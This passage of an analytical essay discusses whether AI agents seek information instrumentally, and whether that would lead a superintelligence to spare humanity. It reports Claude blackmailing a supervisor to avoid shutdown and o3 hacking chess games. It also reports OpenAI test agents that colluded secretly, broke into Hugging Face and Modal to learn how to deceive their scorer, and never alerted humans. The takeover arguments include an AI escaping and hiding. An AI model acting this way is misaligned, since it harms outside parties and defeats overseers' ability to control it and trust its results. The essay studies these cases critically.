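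Summerfield and colleagues also ask what the results should be compared with. In a study of models playing chess against a powerful program, o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and they accept that the study's claim is warranted for o3. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and these might just have been bad moves.

They suggest testing the shutdown results with a harmless equivalent. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better, and see whether it wavers between them. If it does, wavering between a maths task and a shutdown request may show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently. This is close to DeepMind's explanation, and it fits the 15% rate for o4-mini better than the 88% to 95% rates for the three strongest models.

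Summerfield and colleagues object to elaborate fictional scenarios for a similar reason. In an experiment that attracted much attention in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 read invented emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experimenters acknowledged that they had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways for it to meet its goal. Summerfield and colleagues liken such a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance tells us little about what the actor would do offstage.

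They argue that the experiments were not rigorous enough to support strong conclusions in either direction. They do not claim that AI systems can't scheme or won't learn to. The comparison with an actor is also limited, because a model connected to real computers can do damage even if it is playing a part.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

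OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. An agent completes a task by using one specified flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions allowed only that flaw and warned that any other route would count as failure. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be hacked through the specified flaw, although no task was meant to be impossible.

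OpenAI also meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined.

The agents had already worked out their flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked in records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, so that they could deceive it. In fact, OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

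An earlier report in Fortune (2026) gave a simpler motive, that the models were looking for answers so they could pass the test. METR used other AI agents to classify the reasons in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
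| Finding a solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for around 60% was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check the classifications in detail and says these two motives were often hard to tell apart. The two accounts therefore differ less than they seem to, and in both the agents were looking for information they could use to get a passing score.

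Several agents also gave up information, or the chance of it, when pursuing it did not seem worthwhile. One had prepared an experiment that would reveal more about the scorer when it submitted its work. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the evidence for its current approach was already more than 90% certain, that the experiment could help in less than 5% of cases, and that the risk to its own task might be over 20%. It cancelled the experiment. Another agent, which had organized much of the group's research, hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the machines running the test. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may simply have run out of budget. Bostrom expects an agent to give up information in this way if it values knowledge only as a means.

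Other behaviour fits that picture less well. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined because they hoped to find something interesting to share. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn about the scorer. One mentioned intellectual value among its reasons for helping another agent.

### Whose interests the agents overrode

The agents harmed Hugging Face most directly, spreading through its systems and taking private database records and repositories. They also took over a computing environment rented by a customer of another company, Modal, and used it in the attack. OpenAI lost control of parts of its research infrastructure.

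Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

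As Omohundro would have expected, the agents tried other methods besides breaking in. At first they requested access to private datasets, and a few succeeded. One agent suggested to the group that they email a dataset's owner to ask for permission. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. METR thinks the agent that vetoed it probably also took part in the break-in.

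### What the agents adopted for themselves

The agents' assignment was to get the flag through a particular flaw, and nobody at OpenAI asked them to investigate the scorer. Many agents instead pursued a passing score, and searched for information about the scorer as a means to that end. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and notes that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

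Their willingness to work together may have a different cause. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and some may have treated requests from the group as instructions. Agents had also been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, so some of what they did in July may have been habit. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so it is unclear how many agents worked out for themselves that they should study the scorer and how many had learned to do so or were following the others.

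Some of the criticisms that Summerfield and colleagues published a year before the attack don't apply to it. Hugging Face was a real company, and the instructions discouraged cheating instead of hinting at it. METR also counted how many agents took part, so the evidence doesn't rest on a few striking quotations.

But there was no control group, such as similar agents with only solvable tasks. The 700 attackers were also not independent cases, because they read one another's messages and about 95% of them were copies of the same internal research model. The evidence about their motives comes from their written reasoning, and researchers disagree about how well such reasoning reflects what produces a model's behaviour. The analysis of this reasoning relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining attackers. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but couldn't rule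 it out.

Even with these weaknesses, the attack is the best evidence so far that current agents will seek information as a means to another goal, and will take it from people without their consent. It is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do with humanity. The agents were looking for code and records of past runs, which they could copy without needing anything more from the people who had produced them. They also had no control over whether those people lived or died, and METR did not investigate whether the agents would have been willing to cause more serious harm.

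## What information is worth to an agent with another goal

One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack cancelled an experiment because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what it was likely to learn. Decision theory has a standard way to make this comparison, which largely supports the claim that almost any goal makes information useful. It does not settle how useful information is, or to which agents.

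The value of information is how much an agent's expected result improves because it can learn something before it decides. Suppose the agent can run an experiment whose possible results are e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub> and so on. The value of the experiment is then:

VoI = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(e<sub>k</sub>) × max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a) | e<sub>k</sub>] − max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a)]

U(a) is how well action a serves the agent's final goal, and E is the expected value. The first term is the expected value of the best action after each possible result, averaged over the results according to their probabilities. The second term is the value the agent can expect if it chooses straight away. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) use an equivalent formula in *All Substitution Is Local*, and Bostrom gives the same definition in words.

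### Two plans and a survey

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has found an ore deposit that is equally likely to be rich or poor. Plan A is to mine the deposit, which yields 100 tonnes of paperclips if the ore is rich and nothing if it is poor. Plan B is to use scrap metal, which yields 60 tonnes either way. Plan A has an expected yield of 50 tonnes, so without more information the maximizer chooses plan B.

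A survey station near the deposit could show whether the ore is rich or poor. If it finds rich ore, the machine will choose plan A and get 100 tonnes. If it finds poor ore, the machine will choose plan B and get 60. Before the survey, the machine expects an average of 80 tonnes, so the survey is worth 20 tonnes.

Now suppose somebody offers the machine 25 tonnes of paperclips to destroy the station before it completes the survey. The machine would have to fall back on plan B, but 60 plus 25 is 85, which is more than 80. It destroys the station, even though the information was worth 20 tonnes of paperclips to it. If the survey had already been complete, the station would have been worth nothing for this decision, and the machine would have accepted any offer unless it expected to have more questions later.

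The 20 tonnes is both the expected gain from the survey and the most the machine would give up for it, because the machine cares only about the expected number of paperclips. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes these two measures, which can differ for an agent that dislikes risk. If the machine's satisfaction grew with the square root of its paperclips, for example, it would give up only a little over 18 tonnes for the survey.

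The survey's value also depends on what the machine already believes about the ore.

| Probability that the ore is rich | Expected yield without the survey | Expected yield with it | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 60% | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| 90% | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The survey is worth most when the two plans look equally good, and less as the agent becomes more certain which is better. So even a very useful source can lose its value for a given question as the agent gets closer to the answer.

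### Why free information doesn't lower the expected result

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that accepting free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected result. Skyrms sets out the proof and its assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. In the ore example, the uninformed machine has to choose one plan for both cases. The informed machine can still do that, but it can also choose a different plan for each case. The gain is zero only if the machine would make the same choice whatever it learned, or if it already knows what it will learn.

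Skyrms notes that the statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem before Good, in 1954, and that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, in a manuscript later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

The theorem concerns expected results, so information can still leave an agent worse off in a particular case. Suppose the survey is right only 75% of the time. If it indicates rich ore, plan A has an expected yield of 75 tonnes, so the machine follows the survey, and its overall expected yield rises from 60 to 67.5 tonnes. But in one case out of eight, the survey wrongly indicates rich ore and the machine gets nothing, when ignoring the survey would have yielded 60 tonnes.

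The proof also assumes that looking doesn't change the thing that matters. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it's dry.

Another assumption is that the agent expects to learn properly and then act sensibly on what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This prisoner would do better to avoid the experiment. A machine might have a similar reason to avoid talking to people if it expected them to manipulate it in ways it couldn't correct for, though a superintelligence would probably be less vulnerable to this than a weaker system.

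### Comparing sources

Good's theorem compares having a source with having none. In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proved a theorem that compares one source with another. Source B is a "garbling" of source A if adding random noise to A's reports could reproduce B's. For example, reversing the perfect survey's result at random one time in four turns it into the 75% accurate one.

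As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, every decision-maker that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability does at least as well with an information source as with a garbled version of it, whatever its goals and prior beliefs. The converse also holds, so if neither of two sources is a garbling of the other, some decision-makers do better with one and some with the other.

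Instrumental convergence may lead very different agents to want information, but no single ranking of a telescope against a census is right for all of them. Even when they all rank one source at least as high as another, some may value the two equally.

### How much a little information adds

Information that doesn't change a decision has no instrumental value, even if it is directly relevant to that decision. If the ore survey were right only 60% of the time, a report of rich ore would raise plan A's expected yield to 60 tonnes, the same as plan B's. The machine would have no reason to change plans, so the survey would be worth nothing.

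Information need not have diminishing returns, because the first small amount may be worthless and later amounts valuable. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this observation to a 1984 paper by the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, and shows that the returns depend on which information the agent gets. If each amount comes in its most useful form, the returns never increase and even the first small amount is worth something. If it comes in its least useful form, the first small amount is worthless for almost any starting belief.

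Suppose the 60% accurate survey in the ore example were replaced by one that gives the correct answer 3% of the time and no answer otherwise. The two surveys provide about the same amount of information by Shannon entropy, a standard measure. But the new survey is worth 3% of 20 tonnes, or 0.6 tonnes, while the old one is worth nothing. The quantity of information that people produce is therefore a poor guide to what an AI would give up to get it.

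### Adding one source to another

Each additional source of information often adds less than the one before. If two stations offered the same perfect survey, either would be worth 20 tonnes alone, but once the machine had one result, the other would add nothing. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) formalizes such cases and the opposite case, in which sources are complements and make each other more valuable.

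As an example of complements, suppose plan A works only if two hidden switches are in the same position, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Looking at one switch is worth nothing because the chance of a match stays at 50%, but looking at both is worth the full 20 tonnes. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) discusses signals with this structure, which computer scientists call XOR. Each signal alone scores 0 on the paper's measure of how well somebody can estimate the answer, while the two together score 1/4.

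Shah and colleagues show that the same two information sources can be substitutes or complements depending on what the agent believes. Their agent has a safe action and two gambles, each of which yields 12 if a particular state of the world is true. Each source indicates imperfectly whether one of those two states is true. When the agent is undecided between the gambles, each source alone is worth 2.5. After the agent consults one, the other is worth only about 0.09 on average, because both help with the same choice.

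When the agent strongly favours the safe action, one of the two sources can't change its choice, so that source is worth nothing alone. But consulting it first raises the value of the other source by a quarter, because ruling out one possibility makes it easier to tell the remaining ones apart. Shah and colleagues prove that one source can reduce the value of another only if its own results might change the agent's current choice.

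Information from people therefore won't necessarily lose its value as an AI learns more from elsewhere. A better theory of how brains work, for instance, might make observations of living people more informative. But however the sources interact, together they can't be worth more than perfect information, because once an agent knows everything relevant to a decision, more information can't improve that decision. In the ore example, the limit is 20 tonnes.

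### When an agent would rather not know

The most common reason to decline information is that getting it uses up more than it is worth. If the survey used up 21 tonnes, the machine would be better off choosing plan B without it. As Bostrom points out, an agent's final goal might also include not knowing certain facts, though few goals are likely to.

Other people's reactions can also make knowledge harmful. Robbers have no reason to threaten a bank guard for a safe's combination if they know he has never learned it. If he learns it and they find out, he is in more danger, even if the bank told him for free. Bostrom notes that the standard model ignores such cases because it assumes that agents can't see into one another's minds. AI systems that could inspect each other's memories would violate this assumption more often than people do. They might stay ignorant to make a commitment believable.

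Philosophers disagree about whether to call these cases exceptions to Good's theorem. Wheeler describes a common view among Bayesians that the cases only involve a hidden cost of learning, so the information was never free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and questions what his proof presupposes. The disagreement matters little for predicting an AI's behaviour, since the agent turns down the information either way.

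The agent's decision theory can matter more. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that you had taken them. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a psychological test predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You can take it alone or with a transparent box containing $1,000. The test is right more than 60% of the time, whichever choice people make.

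An evidential decision theorist who can't look inside the opaque box takes only that box and expects more than $600,000. Suppose the experimenter offers a free look and says that the test is just as accurate for people who get this offer. After looking, the evidential theorist would take both boxes whatever the opaque box contained, since that always adds $1,000. But taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque one is empty, so accepting the look would lower the expected result to less than $401,000, and the evidential theorist refuses it.

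*Can free evidence be bad?* finds that Good's theorem also does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, given plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. An agent has imprecise beliefs if, for example, it puts the chance of rich ore somewhere between 30% and 70%. These results make it less certain that every capable agent would always accept free information, but they do little to weaken the more modest claim that most agents will usually find some information useful.

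### The price of a particular source

That modest claim is about information in general. Whether an agent keeps a particular source depends on how much it adds to the agent's other available sources and on what the agent would gain by getting rid of it.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer also has free access to the 75% accurate survey, with which it expects to make 67.5 tonnes. The perfect survey would raise this to 80, so the station now adds at most 12.5 tonnes, and the machine would destroy it in exchange for 13. If the machine could get the perfect answer elsewhere for free, it would destroy the station for any gain, even though the answer would be just as useful. Upkeep makes the station worth even less to the machine. Good's theorem guarantees only that free information from any source is worth at least zero.

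The value of information to such an agent has no fixed maximum either. If both plans yielded a trillion times as much, the survey would be worth 20 trillion tonnes, and an offer of 25 tonnes for the station would be trivial. An AI with a vast project might therefore give up a lot of resources for a fact that improved its plans only slightly. Bostrom expects an agent to place a very high value on improving its own thinking if its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence. But high stakes would also make computers, laboratories and telescopes more valuable to it. The stakes would give it a reason to keep people only if people could improve its decisions in a way that its other sources couldn't, and by more than it would gain from removing them.

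## The argument that seeking information would protect humanity

Several writers believe that people would meet this condition. In their view, a machine that sought knowledge would find human civilization so informative, and so hard to replace, that it would leave people alive even if it cared nothing for them. This preservation argument uses the same reasoning from ends to means as the grim prediction. That is much of its appeal, because nobody has to give the machine humane values first. Its defenders seldom set out the steps separately, but the argument needs five premises:

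1. Information helps an agent to achieve almost any final goal.
2. Humanity is a rich source of information that the AI lacks.
3. Records, samples and simulations cannot replace that source.
4. The information is worth more to the AI than the cost and risk of leaving humanity in place.
5. Keeping the source means keeping a civilization, in a condition that people would accept.

If all five are true, an AI with almost any final goal would keep human civilization going and treat it tolerably well.

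Decision theory largely supports the first premise, and there are some arguments for each of the others. A living society keeps producing information that existing records do not contain. People invent words, machines and jokes, and they react to unforeseen events. The AI might need to know most of what it hoped to learn from watching people before it could simulate them accurately. People use very little matter and energy compared with what the rest of the solar system contains. Captives behave differently from free people, so an AI that kept only a few thousand prisoners would learn mainly how people behave in captivity.

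### Unsimulated complexity

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, bases the argument on the idea that learning is a kind of compression. A table of a planet's position on every night for a century fills many pages, but someone who knows the laws of motion can replace it with a few numbers and calculate the rest. The essay similarly treats a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, as a compressed form of the internet, and the model's answers as decompression. The better an agent compresses what it observes, the more accurate its beliefs are, and the better it can pursue whatever goal it has.

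An agent that wants to improve in this way needs something new to compress, and the author denies that simulations can supply it. When a chess program plays against itself, it only works out what the rules already implied. New patterns have to come from outside, and most of the universe has few to offer, since it consists of empty space, stars and balls of gas. Life on Earth and human civilization are the largest known deposit of complexity. The author calls humanity "the Potosí mine of pure complexity", after the silver mountain in what is now Bolivia. (The comparison is unfortunate, since the Spanish worked Potosí with forced labour and the richest ore ran out.)

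This gives premises 2 and 3 less support than the author supposes. A pattern can be complex, new and compressible without affecting paperclip production. Simulations are also more useful than the author allows, because an agent with limited computing power can't work out all the consequences of the rules it knows. Chess programs, for example, have become stronger than any human player by playing against themselves.

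The author connects human patterns with paperclips by imagining that a paperclip maximizer spreading through space might meet a rival screwdriver maximizer. Any pattern in human civilization might help in the contest, so destroying humanity would mean destroying training data. The chance that this data would help may be tiny, but the stakes are enormous.

Suppose the contest will decide who gets a billion star systems, and that studying people would raise the paperclip maximizer's chance of winning by one in a million. The study would be worth a thousand star systems, far more than the Earth is worth as raw material in peacetime. But the prospect of war makes raw material more valuable too. If turning the Earth into ships and computers would raise the chance of winning by two in a million, the machine would do that instead. The existence of a rival therefore gives the machine a strong reason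 to want information, but isn't enough to establish premise 4.

The argument for premise 5 is that the machine would want clean data. The more it interfered with people, the more it would be studying its own influence, just as a language model trained on another model's output picks up that model's patterns. So after escaping onto the internet and securing its survival, the machine would avoid notice and work on leaving the planet. It would build its infrastructure far from Earth and leave part of itself behind to watch. People might never find out that it had escaped.

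A commenter asked how likely it was that happy, undisturbed humans were the best possible source of novelty, rather than enslaved humans or a more compliant engineered species. The author replied that interference would contaminate the data. That answer is reasonable if the machine's goal is to learn how human societies develop on their own, but not if its goal is only to gather new ideas, which people might also produce under orders. An observer that never interferes would also not stop a plague or a nuclear war, even if the societies it was observing were about to be destroyed.

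The author also argues that as people have grown more powerful, they have done more to preserve unspoiled complexity, for example by campaigning for the environment, protecting isolated islanders from contact, and sterilizing Mars probes. The sterilizing of probes best supports the argument, since contamination could ruin a search for Martian life. The other two examples probably stem at least as much from moral concern and love of nature, which we can't assume a machine would share. The author calls the essay speculative and suggests studying whether AI models show any preference for complexity.

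### A machine that wants to learn

The paperclip maximizer in that essay seeks information only as a means. In *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, another LessWrong essay, the AI's final goal is to learn and grow, so it prefers any state of the world in which it has more knowledge and greater capabilities.

The author admits that an information-seeking AI might try to dominate or eliminate everyone who could compete with it. But it might instead realize that it lived in symbiosis with people, who would supply it with information, creativity and challenges, as well as electricity and electronic components. It would therefore protect them, if necessary from themselves. It might act against nuclear proliferation or research that makes viruses more dangerous, by methods ranging from education to coercion and sabotage.

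The essay does not show that symbiosis would serve the AI's goal better than domination. The AI's need for electricity is a reason to keep people only until machines can run the power stations. The essay also compares the arrangement to farming, in which cows, pigs and chickens have multiplied because people eat them. Farming shows that a stronger species may keep a weaker one alive because it is useful, but it is weak support for premise 5, as one commenter pointed out by describing the lives of battery hens.

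The two essays also predict opposite treatment of people. In one, the machine leaves people alone to avoid spoiling the data, while in the other it manages their affairs to avoid losing them. A machine that wanted both clean data and a secure supply of it would have to give up some of one for the other, and people would have no say in how much.

A paperclip maximizer values knowledge only as far as it helps to make paperclips, whereas a machine with learning as its final goal may also seek facts that have no practical use. This form of the argument covers only machines with that goal, rather than almost any AI, which is why people who find it persuasive, such as Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, take an interest in building curious machines. Premise 1 is true by definition for these machines, but the other four premises still need a defence. Such a machine can learn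 from records and distant stars, and it may use the Earth's matter to build more computers to learn with.

### Unique people and possible aliens

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) presents around forty arguments for sparing humanity to a hostile AI, in the hope that it would read them early in its development. He estimated about a 1% chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) drew on his work for a similar letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, which Chakrabarti (2025) revised as *Epistle to the Successor*.

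Turchin argues that each person holds a lot of unique information, which may be easy to preserve but almost impossible to reconstruct. He considers even one death an irreversible loss, so he advises the AI to look for cures. He adds that the Earth itself may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe. Since nobody knows which information will prove critical to long-term survival, he concludes that the AI should preserve all of it.

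That last step needs more support. An AI that doesn't know which information will matter has a reason to keep whatever takes few resources to keep, but if it kept everything, it would have nothing left to build with. It would still have to choose what to keep, and it would compare people with other things that might also prove informative.

Turchin argues that a superintelligence would try to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large and old universe, because the answer would help it predict what it might meet in space. It could simulate the human past to estimate how often a history like ours produces an AI, and what kinds of AI other histories produce. Those simulations would be harder to build if it had destroyed humanity early on.

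Participants in earlier online discussions had taken this idea further. They argued that a superintelligence could study the species that built it to learn about species that might have built distant rivals, which it can't yet observe. Humanity is the only known case of evolution producing minds that could build thinking machines. People might remain worth studying for billions of years to a machine whose survival might depend on understanding other such cases. This reasoning would apply even to a machine that wanted only to make gold atoms, though its proponents did not claim that it covered every superintelligence. Chakrabarti similarly describes humanity as a source of data for an AI that may one day meet other biological species that act in groups.

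The argument about aliens offers the best candidate for information that would be both useful to a paperclip maximizer and hard to find elsewhere. On this argument, people are good evidence about aliens, and knowing about aliens might matter a great deal to the machine. It is less clear why the machine would need living people for this, rather than a detailed history of them.

Chakrabarti also argues for preserving a whole civilization. Among billions of people, a few may produce insights or works of art unlike anything before them, and most of the others sustain the society that makes this possible. If nobody can tell in advance who the few will be, preserving a small sample of people isn't enough. He adds that human ways of handling information might complement a machine's, so the machine might benefit from keeping both.

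Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of reasoning in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the website for their book. They argue that a superintelligence that wanted diverse advice could design many AI minds, which could be far more varied than human minds while using much less energy. They add that a human working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. Their argument is a strong objection to keeping people as advisers but a weaker one to keeping them as specimens, because a mind the AI designed would be poor evidence about what evolution produces on other planets.

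Turchin does not insist on premise 3. If the AI must kill people, he asks it to freeze their brains, or at least scan them and keep the data, so that it can bring them back later. He estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store the information about humanity. An AI could therefore accept all his claims about the value of human information without keeping anyone alive.

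### Reasons that do not depend on information

The letters combine the preservation argument with other reasons for sparing people. To separate them, suppose the AI already had a perfect copy of everything it could ever learn from humanity. Any reason for sparing people that would still apply does not depend on the AI seeking information.

An AI with a perfect copy of human knowledge would still have a reason to preserve people for their labour. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler argued that machines would need people to help them reproduce, and Turchin suggests that an AI might employ people in factories or to sort garbage. The novelist Vernor Vinge regarded people as a backup, since they would build thinking machines again if all the existing ones failed.

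Miller and colleagues argue that an AI which killed its makers and took their property would find it harder to trade with other AIs. They extend the point to other civilizations, which might be watching the Earth or meet the AI later, and might treat it according to how it had treated humanity. This argument is about reputation, and knowing everything about people would not improve the reputation of an AI that had killed them.

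Another argument relies on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed that people promise to have any friendly AI they built simulate hostile ones and switch off those that destroyed the simulated humanity. A hostile AI could then never be sure that it was not in a simulation. Turchin adds that the simulation might be inside another, so an AI that broke out of one would remain under observation. On this argument, the AI would spare people to pass a test, whether or not it could learn anything from them.

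Some arguments are harder to classify. Miller and colleagues tell the AI that most people would happily keep producing training data if they could live at least as well as they do now. This is an information argument, but it also proposes a trade in which the AI has to treat people decently, which would help with premise 5. It works only if the AI can't get the data without people's consent. Turchin warns the AI that only its creators know what its goals were supposed to be, and that it will never find out if it kills them. That may matter to an AI that is unsure of its goals, but not to a paperclip maximizer, which judges everything by its present goal regardless of what its makers meant.

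*Paperclips Can't Fight Back* draws a different conclusion from instrumental convergence, arguing that many final goals, if pursued competently, may favour spreading intelligence through the universe while preserving individuality. That would be a reason to fill the universe with different minds, but they would not have to be human.

Turchin adds the reasons together in an equation, which in shortened form is:

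U(preserving humans) = U(satisfying simulators) + U(other uses of humans) + U(keeping a deal) − U(removing human risks) − U(human atoms and habitat)

In the deal, people create the AI and it repays them with kindness. Information belongs under "other uses", along with labour. Adding up the terms makes sense when asking whether an AI would spare humanity for any reason. But the preservation argument makes the stronger claim that the need for information would be enough, so the information alone has to outweigh the two losses at the end of the equation.

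### When only some of the premises hold

It also has to outweigh them when compared with every other way of getting the information, because the AI has more options than keeping humanity or destroying it. The following table uses invented values for how much each option would advance the AI's goals, whatever they are.

| What the AI keeps | Value of the information | Cost and risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
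| Existing records | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Records and brain scans | 95 | 1 | 94 |
| Records and a small captive population | 99 | 2 | 97 |
| The whole civilization | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Premises 1 and 2 are true in this example. Information from people is very valuable to the AI, and a living civilization provides more of it than anything else. The AI still keeps a small captive population and gets rid of everyone else, because keeping the whole civilization would add one unit of information and eight units of cost.

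With different numbers, the AI might leave the civilization alone. It would do so if captives behaved so unnaturally that the third option provided only 85 units of information, and if records and scans provided less. It would also do so with the original values if leaving the civilization alone meant losing less than 3 units. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than the argument needs. People don't have to be irreplaceable, as long as the AI would lose more by replacing them than it would gain.

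One of the argument's main strengths is therefore that keeping people would take few resources, but the estimate has to include everything needed for the life described in premise 5. Turchin calculates that an AI could house all of humanity using less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system. That figure assumes a space station with ten tonnes of material per person. He acknowledges that preserving the whole Earth early in the AI's development would take the most resources of any option.

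The argument also needs the remaining premises. Without premise 1, the AI might have no use for what people could teach it, and without premise 2, it would learn from something else. If only premise 5 fails, the AI keeps humanity as a source of information, but in conditions like those of laboratory animals or livestock.

If only the first two premises hold, the AI has a reason to thoroughly collect what people know. It would copy libraries and databases, sequence genomes, and question and watch people, using whichever methods used the fewest resources. Meanwhile, it would have some reason to protect people and their records, since a war or a fire in an uncopied archive could destroy information it had not yet collected. Once it had what it needed, that reason would disappear. How long a superintelligence would keep protecting people would depend on how fast it could copy what they knew and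 whether they kept producing new information it needed.

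## Whether records, samples or simulations could replace living people

An AI that wanted information about people could try to get it without preserving human civilization. It could record what people know, keep a few of them alive, or simulate them. The preservation argument holds only if all three are poor substitutes and people can teach the AI something it can't learn elsewhere.

A record of humanity could in principle hold everything that people had written, built or remembered up to the day the AI made it, but nothing they would have done afterward. An AI that cared only about the past could do without people once its record was complete, but one that also wanted what people had yet to produce would need living people, or something that behaved enough like them.

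### How little room a record takes

Turchin estimates how much matter an AI would need for each way of preserving humanity.

| What the AI keeps | Mass |
|---|---|
| The information about humans | Several milligrams |
| A small group of people in a space station | Several thousand tonnes or less |
| All of humanity in a space station | About 100 billion tonnes |
| The Earth | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> tonnes |

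Turchin uses these figures to show that keeping people would take few resources, which is true relative to the Earth's. But by the same figures, even the small group would take about a trillion times as much matter as the record. An AI that seeks only the information would choose the record, unless living people could provide information that the record lacks.

The estimate of milligrams is probably too low. Turchin expects milligrams of storage to hold exabytes of data, and one exabyte shared among eight billion people is 125 megabytes each. That is enough for everything most people will ever write, but not for a brain scan. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, so a scan using one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, 800,000 times as much. The record of humanity would then weigh kilograms. This hardly helps Turchin's case, since a few kilograms are still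 tiny compared with the mass of a space station.

Making the record is harder than storing it. Nobody can yet scan a human brain in that much detail, and until an AI could, living people would be the only source of whatever they had never written down, such as how a glassblower judges when the glass is hot enough. A record also contains only what somebody thought to include, whereas a living glassblower can try something new when asked. Living people would lose that advantage if the AI could run the scan as a simulation and question it instead.

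On another page of their book's website, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that values people as historical relics might preserve human brains in amber or keep a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged. The most plausible way they can think of for humanity to live on after a superintelligence is for the AI to meet aliens who buy a copy of the file and run digital humans for their own purposes. They don't consider this a happy ending. Turchin also thinks an AI might trade information about humans with alien AIs, and offers this as a reason to preserve some people, but the AI would need only a good record of humans to make such a trade.

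### What a sample would miss

If an AI did need living people, it might not need many. Suppose it wants to know what proportion of humanity would accept a certain offer, and it puts the offer to *n* people chosen at random. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the sample's proportion and the true one, is at most:

0.5 / √n

For 10,000 people, the error is 0.5/100, or half a percentage point. The size of the population hardly matters, so 10,000 people represent eight billion almost as well as they represent a single country. Keeping more people would soon add very little, because the AI would need 100 times as many to make the error ten times smaller.

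A random sample may miss rare traits, however. The last column of the following table gives the chance that a sample includes at least one person with a one-in-a-million trait.

| People in the sample | Largest standard error | Chance of including the rare trait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 percentage points | 63% |
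| 100,000,000 | 0.005 percentage points | Almost 100% |

If one person in a million has a trait, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people have it, but a random sample of 10,000 will probably include none of them. This supports Chakrabarti's argument that a small sample would be inadequate if a few unpredictable people produce the most valuable insights. The AI could instead use its records to choose people with unusual genomes or lives, but this would work only for traits it already knew how to recognize.

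A sample of 10,000 people also leaves out nearly everyone's memories, since it includes only one person in 800,000. But memories concern the past, so an AI that could scan brains could record them first.

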